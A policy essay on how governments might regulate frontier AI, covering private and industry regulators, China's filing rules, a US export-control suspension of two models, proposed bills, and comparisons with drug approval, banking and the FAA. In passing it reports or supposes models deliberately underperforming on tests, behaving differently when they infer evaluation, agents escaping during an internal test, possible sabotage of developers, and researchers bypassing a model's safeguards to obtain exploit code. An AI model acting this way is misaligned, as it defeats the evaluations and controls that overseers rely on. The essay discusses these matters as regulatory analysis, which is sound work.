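A government can judge a licensed regulator by results it can count, such as crashes per million miles for self-driving cars, but catastrophes are too rare for this to work. Suppose the target is a yearly risk of catastrophe of no more than 1% among a regulator's clients. A regulator that just meets the target has a 95% chance of five years without a catastrophe. One whose clients run a 5% risk every year still has a 77% chance, so the government would probably renew both licences.

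The government could check private regulators' findings by testing the companies itself. Thomas (2026) objects in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that this would repeat the regulators' work. He also argues that because participation in SB 813 is voluntary, it does nothing about the competition that leads developers to spend too little on safety.

### An industry body under government supervision

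Thomas, a Harvard law student, prefers the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US securities brokers. Brokers must join, and their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and can reverse minor changes within 60 days. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business.

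Under his proposal, Congress would require every frontier developer to join a similar body, probably built from the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. The body could suspend the model if the developer skipped them, and a federal agency could step in if the body did nothing. The body could carry out audits itself or set rules for outside auditors, and industry fees would let it pay market salaries.

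The proposal would bind Anthropic's competitors to the same rules, which addresses the reason Anthropic gave for weakening its pledge to pause. A company cannot bind its competitors on its own, and rivals that agreed on safety rules among themselves could face challenges under competition law.

The obvious danger is capture, in which the companies come to control the body that oversees them. Thomas answers that companies already influence policy through lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. He also wants independent directors, strong protection for whistleblowers and a supervising agency that is willing to intervene. But FINRA has too many members for any one of them to run it, while the AI body might have a dozen, each with a seat on the board. If they all wanted a weaker test, the independent directors would have to find technical grounds to refuse. Thomas sees the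 small number as an advantage because the agency could watch each company closely, but it could do so only if it had people who understand the tests.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a simpler change that needs neither a market nor an industry body. A state could collect a levy from large developers, use it to pay auditors a fixed rate, and assign the auditors itself. Illinois already plans to charge developers fees to administer its Act. Companies could reasonably object to giving their secrets to an auditor they had not vetted. METR, for example, disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. The state would therefore have to approve auditors' security in advance.

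### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors to draw from. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since only someone with the same expertise can judge the work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and contrasts METR's team with the resident examiners at large banks. METR has shown that six people can still examine one claim in depth, so it matters a great deal who chooses the claim.

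Developers repeatedly use the same few auditors. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo tested Astra before becoming an embedded assessor. Companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would further shrink the supply of evaluators and make companies harder to compare. Funding has become less of a constraint, at least for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

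Auditors can use AI to get through more material, but the results are less reliable. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had AI agents do much of their analysis because there was more material than they could read themselves. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards cover how to gather evidence and document a conclusion, which is enough for deciding whether a company held a review it had promised. They don't define what counts as a pass for a model's alignment or for a monitoring system. In September 2026, Krywko found no accepted standard for a rigorous AI audit, and the measurements are also unsettled. In August, Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who they infer the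 user is. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked for an AI laboratory. The written reasoning of newer models no longer shows when they have recognised someone, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field does not know how to solve this. An evaluator working inside Anthropic or OpenAI may therefore see more cautious behaviour from a model than the public does.

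## Filing and approval before release

An auditor who doubts a developer's safety claims can write a critical report, but the developer can still release the model. Under an approval system, the developer has to satisfy the state first. Suppose a model scores just below the pass mark on a virology test, and officials can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or deliberately underperformed. A disclosure law would let the company release the model on schedule once it published the score, while an approval law would keep the model off the market until the company produced better evidence. Approval therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, which loses money while it waits and so has a reason to develop more convincing tests. The delay also affects everyone who would have benefited from the model.

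### China's filing system

Among the major AI powers, China comes closest to requiring approval before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the state. In practice, that includes most public chatbots. A filing in Chinese law normally means notifying the authorities rather than asking permission, but companies generally wait until the regulator has accepted it before opening a service to the public.

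The company applies to the regulator's office in its province, submitting its security assessment, terms of service, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the service, then pass the file to the national administration for a final decision. A product that runs on somebody else's filed model needs only a simpler provincial registration.

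The national cybersecurity standards committee set out what the assessment must contain in its Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, published in February 2024. A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text asks the company to:

- check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, of which 96% must be acceptable;
- write at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer 90% acceptably;
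- write at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and show that it refuses 95% of them;
- write at least 500 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and show that it refuses no more than 5%.

The last requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

The company writes the questions and may grade the answers itself, so it could pass by writing easy questions. Chinese officials' own testing is the main check on this. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance with batches of questions. An employee of one company said the company had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months. Chinese regulators therefore rely less on what companies report than California's do, but a company may not know what it has to prove.

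The assessment is mostly about content. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, beginning with material that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. Others include discrimination, breaches of business ethics, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. Under the document, companies should also pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone make malware or biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. The Measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company whose agents escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did, would not have broken the filing rules.

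The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, and the total had roughly doubled by November 2025. A state can evidently check hundreds of AI services before release without shutting down the industry. But while an official can read a chatbot's answer to decide whether it is politically acceptable, nobody can tell from reading answers whether a model would sabotage its developer.

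### How Washington halted two models without a licensing law

The United States has no approval system for AI models, but its export-control order of 12 June 2026 took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market three days after their release. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which lets his department tell a single company in confidence that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he cited: a rule about items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim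 controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Neither power fits the order well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that anything has been exported. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The government could reply that access does transfer some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers, but that would not explain why the order covered citizens of allied countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

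The government has published little of its evidence. Lutnick's letter said officials feared that foreign military intelligence could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

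Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of that evidence. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn. But Anthropic was testing whether its own product deserved to be withdrawn, and the government has not published an analysis to compare with its results.

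Members of Congress from both parties wanted such an analysis. In a letter of 18 June, they asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's testing centre, CAISI, was responsible for such assessments and that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies.

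The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about ways round its safeguards, and computing power for official research. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, it is unclear why the government withdrew the models.

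For those eighteen days, Anthropic, like a company seeking approval, had to satisfy officials before it could sell its product, though nobody had published the standard it had to meet. Other developers took notice. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they bypassed the voluntary system of testing before release.

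Export controls are a poor substitute for a licensing law, however. A developer able to check nationality could have kept selling both models to Americans, and the order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using them. The department also could not have used this power against a model that endangered only people in the United States. Anthropic objected to the process but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

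### What Congress is considering

Several proposals would create a law of that kind, but most would not require approval. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in autumn 2025. The act would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

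Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the minimum fine at $100,000 for each day a model stays available in breach of the rules. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $100,000 in under three minutes. The agency would see the model itself rather than a description of it, but King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the developer would not have to wait for the tests to finish before releasing the model.

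The FRONTIER Act, proposed by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, builds on the state laws. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, it would set federal minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which California's law lacks, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license outside verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover models that a company never sells, but the government would first have to identify the danger.

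Anthropic's draft bill puts an even heavier burden on the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency could suspend a model. Court review would guard against a repeat of June, but if the tests were ambiguous, the government would probably lose and the model would stay on sale.

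Senators were also negotiating a "duty of care" in September. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a standard similar to the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

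| Proposal | What the developer must do | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Submit the model for federal testing before release | The government, if the developer skips the tests | Introduced in 2025; not law |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Hand over the weights 21 days before release | Nobody has to finish testing before release | Introduced |
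| FRONTIER Act | Follow a framework that meets federal minimums | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | In two House committees; Trahan is revising it |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Take reasonable steps and prove it on request | Federal government | Under negotiation in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Test, publish a safety plan and accept outside review | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
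| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | The ban applies automatically | Introduced in September |

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. But *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) found no consensus on what a law should contain or whether it should override state rules. President Trump opposes measures that might slow the industry, and the Democratic majorities reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) are well short of the two-thirds needed to overturn a veto.

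### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of licensing often cite the regulation of medicines as a precedent. *Safe Before Sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends applying much of the FDA's approach to the most capable models.

Congress built drug approval in two steps. In 1937, an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety, but they could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market in 1960 and 1961 by repeatedly asking for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962, Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval and to show that a drug worked through "adequate and well-controlled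 investigations".

This system works because a drug trial can usually answer the regulator's question. Researchers choose a measurable endpoint, such as survival after five years, and randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment, so that a difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. The FDA also employs thousands of people who can interpret the results.

Frontier AI has some reasonable endpoints for misuse. Researchers can randomly assign novices to attempt a laboratory task with or without a model, and they can count how many steps of a simulated cyberattack a model completes. No equivalent exists for whether a model will stay under its developer's control. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise the trial and behave differently because of it. AI models also change faster than drugs. A standard FDA review takes about ten months, while Anthropic released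 Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Mythos 5.

Testing before release can miss rare harms from both drugs and AI models. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of seeing no deaths from it. The FDA can accept that risk because further deaths would occur one at a time, and it can withdraw the drug when reports come in. A model that failed once in 10,000 tasks and handled 100 million tasks a day would fail 10,000 times a day. One of those failures might be a catastrophe, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw the model.

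Supporters of licensing reply that the science of drug testing was also immature until the law required good evidence. They are largely right. After 1962, companies had to pay for controlled trials before they could sell a new drug. The FDA re-examined more than 3,000 products it had cleared before then and removed many that had no good evidence behind them. In 1970, it defined what counts as a well-controlled study. But British researchers had already published a landmark randomised trial, of streptomycin for tuberculosis, in 1948. The 1962 law therefore spread a method that already worked, but nobody has yet invented a way to meet a law requiring proof that a model is aligned.

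The history better supports starting with a limited licence. Officials could withhold approval until they confirm that the developer ran specified misuse tests on the version it plans to release, that outside attackers failed to break out of its test environment, and that its weights are secure. They could add requirements as measurement improves, as Congress did for drugs. The licence would have to state plainly that it does not certify the model as aligned, or customers might take government approval as proof that the model is safe.

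## The staff, pay and computing power of regulators

Officials can confirm that a developer ran the right tests only if they understand those tests. The EU unit that supervises the most capable AI models has about 40 people, although its legal powers over frontier developers are the most extensive outside China.

### Counting the regulators

Reports from the summer of 2026 differ slightly on the size of this unit, which the European Commission calls A.3. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 people, and the Croatian news site tportal, citing Politico, gives 37. The Swedish site Dagens PS quotes an estimate of about 35 from the researcher Théophile Touzet, and a Commission official's figure of about 145 for the whole AI Office. AP reports 38 "additional" people, but it probably means the existing unit, because the number is so close to the others.

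The official figure is a little higher. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the European Parliament before August that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Departures between the two dates could explain the gap, or the Commission may have counted temporary staff that journalists left out. On any of these figures, about a quarter of the office works on the most capable models.

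The unit also gets help from lawyers in the office's compliance unit, A.2, and from the EU's cybersecurity agency. National authorities, which supervise most other AI systems, can offer little help. Rost finds that most member states do not yet have the capacity to enforce the Act.

The AI Office grew more slowly than the Commission had announced. In May 2024, the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Euronews (2025) reported that it had about 100 a year later. The Commission had told member states that the EU's budget to 2027 included no extra funding for the office, according to Euronews (2024).

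The UK AI Security Institute is larger than the EU AI Office. It had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

Official figures are much scarcer in the United States. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. California's Office of Emergency Services is a large disaster agency, but its total headcount is not a measure of how many people there can read a safety assessment. New York's office is not yet enforcing its law.

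| Body | Staff | Money | Computing power | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 145, of whom 35 to 40 are in the safety unit (July 2026) | €46.5 million at the start | No official figure for testing | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 vacancies, lightly taxed |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, of whom 90 are technical (August 2025) | £100 million at the start; about £66 million a year by 2025 | Priority access to national supercomputers | Up to about £145,000 for researchers |
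| US CAISI | No current official figure | Up to $10 million in 2024 | No official figure | Federal scale, mostly capped just under $200,000 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | No official figure for AI | No official figure for AI | Runs no model tests | State pay scale |
| New York's AI office | Not yet enforcing the law | No official figure | No official figure | State pay scale |

Testers need computing power because they have to run a model many times. Part of the search for ways around Astra's safeguards took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. A regulator with 100 chips like OpenAI's would need 83 days to repeat that part. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer with 5,448 chips, could do it in about a day and a half if it did nothing else. But owning a supercomputer helps less with closed models, which normally run on the developer's machines.

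### What 36 people can check

If the EU unit supervised ten developers and each released a major model every ten weeks, it would have 52 releases a year to deal with. That pace is realistic for the leading developers, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra eight weeks apart, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks apart. If the unit's 36 people each worked 44 weeks a year and spent a third of that time on management, guidance and meetings, they would have 1,056 working weeks left, or about 20 per release.

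That would let four people spend five weeks on each model. They could read the developer's safety documents closely, compare them with the code of practice, question its engineers and repeat one or two tests. They would still have to trust the developer about most of what happens inside it, such as how it uses unreleased models and whether its logs contain unreported incidents. METR's employee needed three weeks to attack one part of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

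Legal cases would take up some of this time. If the two proceedings that the Commission is reportedly preparing each occupied five members of the unit for a year, the time left for each release would fall from 20 working weeks to 12. Lawyers from A.2 could do part of that work, but they can't replace the staff who understand the models.

The unit could instead examine one release in four and spend 80 working weeks on each, but it would then have to decide which ones to examine. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) predicts that enforcement will be selective and driven by complaints. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Dagens PS against letting headlines guide the work, because cybersecurity and loss of control could crowd out every other risk. Choosing some models at random would help with both problems, since no developer could be sure of avoiding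 examination.

Pour Demain, a think tank that works on European AI policy, wants the EU AI Office to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office already has nearly 160 staff, but most of them do other work. According to Christoph, Pour Demain's reasoning is that the office's projected staff and budget look too small for the enforcement work ahead. AI Founders reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have backed the same target in an open letter.

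On the same assumptions as before, 160 people would have about 90 working weeks for each release. That would allow a separate team for each of the four dangers the Commission has singled out: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. If the number of releases doubled by 2030, they would have about 45 weeks for each, still more than twice what the unit has now.

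The European Commission (2026) expects to offer about 40 contract posts during 2027, mainly in A.2 and A.3, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan for 53 more people. They won't all work on frontier models, because they would also run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision.

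### Why hiring is hard

AI companies can pay far more than a government. Transformer reports that technical staff at the leading developers can easily earn more than $1 million a year, about ten times the top salary in the AI Office's job postings. The Commission has fixed pay scales, so managers usually cannot offer more to the right person.

The recruitment process drives away some people who would accept the salary. It takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates take other jobs while they wait. Most contract staff can work for EU institutions for no more than six years, according to the European Commission's *IT Service Officer* (2026), a vacancy notice from another department. An expert may hesitate to move to Brussels for a job with that limit.

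The Commission also recruits mainly EU citizens and tries to balance nationalities. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, told Transformer he doubted that any formal rule required this balance. But *Legal Officer* (2026), a European Commission notice for a post in the AI Office, refers to a list of underrepresented member states, so nationality is more than an informal consideration.

EU rules allow the Commission to hire non-EU citizens under certain conditions, but doing so can provoke political opposition. In 2023, it chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist. She withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from President Macron.

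Security clearance is another obstacle for bodies that handle classified material. Vetting can take months and is slower for people who have lived in several countries, as many AI researchers have. An expert without clearance cannot take part in CAISI's classified tests.

The EU unit also had no permanent head from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and two decades of experience in digital policy, but tportal notes that he had not worked directly on AI safety. The office still had no lead scientific adviser then, a year after applications closed.

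The UK has had the most success in solving these problems. Its institute adds a technical allowance to the normal civil-service salary, hires people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts, and was free of much of Whitehall's bureaucracy from the start. Two years after opening, it had hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two people had also left the EU's AI Office for the institute by September 2025. Pay alone may not explain the institute's advantage over the AI Office, because it also had a larger budget and offered research work with no enforcement duties.

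In 2002, the US Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission pay its staff more than the ordinary federal scale, as bank regulators already did. Fewer staff left in the following years, though weak hiring on Wall Street was probably part of the reason. The Biden administration later recruited more than 200 AI specialists across the federal government, but the Trump administration dismissed some of them in early 2025. Recent recruits were the easiest to dismiss because they were still on probation.

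### Three kinds of capture

Regulators who hire from AI companies risk regulatory capture. The term covers lobbying, the movement of staff between government and industry, and a regulator's dependence on the industry's ideas and data. Because these work differently, a rule against one may do nothing about the others.

**Lobbying.** The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want. A company gains a lot from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses little and so has no reason to organise against it. AI companies have increased their lobbying. OpenAI's reported spending on lobbying the US federal government rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. But companies sometimes lobby for stronger rules, as OpenAI did when it asked for SB 53 to be strengthened, and legislators can reject their requests.

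Staff often move between AI companies and governments. An official who hopes to work for a company may treat it gently, and one who used to work for a company may keep friends, habits or shares from the old job. Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety in the EU unit, came from Google. His former colleague Wout Schellaert tested models for OpenAI as a contractor before joining the Commission, which he has since left. Jade Leung went from OpenAI to the UK institute and then became an adviser to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, although he may not lobby ministers for them during his first two years out of office.

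None of this shows that anyone favoured a company. Research on other regulators is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later defended companies had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because winning cases impressed future employers. The risk of favouritism therefore depends on whether companies reward officials for being lenient or for being good at their jobs.

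Regulators depend on the industry for ideas and data, so even one that is honest, well paid and free of conflicts can see the problem as the companies do. Developers invented the safety framework that California and the EU later built into their rules, and they supply most of the data for judging it. If developers overlooked a danger in designing their frameworks, regulators may overlook it too.

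Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence for a study published in 2024. Fifteen mentioned the companies' ability to set the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and nine mentioned control over information. The study recorded the experts' impressions and did not measure how often companies changed a decision. Still, the answers suggest that a rule aimed only at lobbyists would not address much of what worries people in the field.

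The usual argument for hiring from AI companies is that few people outside them have trained a frontier model, and a regulator without such people may not notice that a developer has set itself an easy test. The British and American institutes made recruiting people with experience at frontier companies a performance target, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. The British record gives some support to such hiring, since the institute employs several former company researchers and still published an unflattering result about Astra.

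Governments can reduce the risk without giving up this expertise. They can make recruits sell their shares in AI companies, keep them off cases involving a former employer and make them wait before returning to the industry. A very long wait would deter good candidates, particularly if the regulator offers them only a six-year contract. These rules also do little to stop a regulator from depending on the industry's ideas. To reduce that dependence, it needs its own tests and some staff from universities or other safety-critical industries.

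### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had far more staff, experience and authority than any AI regulator, but it still relied heavily on Boeing, a company it supervised. US law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. Boeing paid the employees and managed their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

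The FAA delegated more of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees as the project went on. It initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that each part of the design met the rules. By the end, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS could move that part by 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor, and it could activate again each time the pilots corrected it.

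Important parts of the FAA did not learn of this change. The safety analysis Boeing had submitted still gave the 0.6-degree figure. The FAA officials who decided what pilots should learn believed that MCAS activated only in rare, high-speed conditions, so they let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

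Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, so having this estimate did not by itself lead to a safe decision.

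The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to end delegation and do all the work itself. In 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed the rules. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them. The FAA approves each employee of a manufacturer who acts for it, assigns its own advisers to these employees, and must review new design features before delegating decisions about them. The law also bans managers from interfering with these employees.

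The reforms did not prevent a panel from blowing out of a MAX in flight in January 2024. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, admitted that the agency had been too "hands off" and had spent too much time auditing paperwork. The FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and limited production. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume some final safety checks on new aircraft, taking turns with FAA inspectors.

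AI regulators have similar reasons to worry about late changes to a product, and about company staff who judge their own employer's work. But Boeing knew the missing number about MCAS, and any aircraft engineer could have understood it. An AI developer may not know whether its model would deceive it, so requiring the developer to share everything it knows would not be enough to answer that question. The FAA could also compare the MAX with established design rules and ground it once the pattern was clear, while most AI regulators have neither comparable rules nor comparable power.

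### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank supervisors let banks measure their own risk, which makes banking a closer comparison to frontier AI. A bank needs capital, meaning money from its owners, to absorb losses on its loans. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed that large international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, with safer types of asset counting for less. Every ordinary company loan counted in full, so a bank needed the same capital whether the borrower was strong or weak.

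The Basel II agreement of 2004 was meant to fix this by letting banks use their own models, with a supervisor's approval. A bank estimated how likely each borrower was to default and, in the advanced version, how much it would lose. A formula turned these estimates into a risk weight. On €100 billion of company loans, the 1988 rule required €8 billion of capital. A bank whose model produced an average weight of 50% needed €4 billion. If the bank adjusted the model and the weight fell to 35%, it needed €2.8 billion and could use the other €1.2 billion elsewhere.

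Supervisors could inspect a bank's risk model, but they could not easily tell whether a low estimate of default risk was wrong. Large companies rarely default, so a few years with few defaults could mean either that the loans were safe or that the model underestimated the risk. The bank also had more analysts than its supervisors and knew its borrowers better.

Britain's supervisor approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, in June 2007. The bank concluded that it had surplus capital and announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. In September, its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The bank failed mainly because it could no longer borrow, not because of the approval, but the approval encouraged it to pay out money shortly before it needed that money.

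Better evidence comes from Germany, where Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared loans under the new models with loans still under the older approach. Banks systematically underestimated default risk on the loans covered by their models. They also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew the risk was greater than they had reported. When the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical borrowers in 2013, their estimates differed enough that a capital ratio of 10% could move up or down by as much as two percentage points.

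Supervisors responded by relying less on the models. Basel III, agreed from 2010 onwards, added a minimum ratio of capital to total exposure that largely ignores how risky each asset is. A 2017 revision added a floor, now being phased in, that keeps a bank's total risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5% of the figure calculated by a standard method. If the standard method counted the €100 billion of loans in full and the bank had no other assets, the bank would need at least €5.8 billion of capital, however low its own model's estimate of risk.

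Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations of the models that 65 banks used to measure their own risk, and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. Its decisions raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion. A regulator with enough specialists can therefore correct self-reported risk, though the work took five years and the banks' models did not change every few weeks.

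An equivalent floor for frontier AI would require certain safeguards for every model above a compute threshold, whatever the developer's own tests found. A developer would then gain less from an easy test, and a small regulator could check whether the safeguards were in place without determining how dangerous the model was. But bank supervisors had decades of records on defaults when they chose their standard weights, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Regulators would have to set the floor by expert judgement, and might require costly safeguards for harmless models or set the floor too low for dangerous ones.

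## The cost of regulating and the cost of waiting

Safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary still cost developers money and make their customers wait. Critics of AI regulation think governments underestimate both the expense and the delay. Other sceptics doubt the rules will have much effect, because they arrive late or come from countries with no frontier developer to regulate.

### The argument for holding back

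The most serious harm from regulation may be delay. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, each month of delay in approving it leaves those flaws open longer. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients who would have benefited. The developer also loses revenue. If a new model would raise a company's $20 billion annual revenue by 5%, each month of delay costs the company about $83 million.

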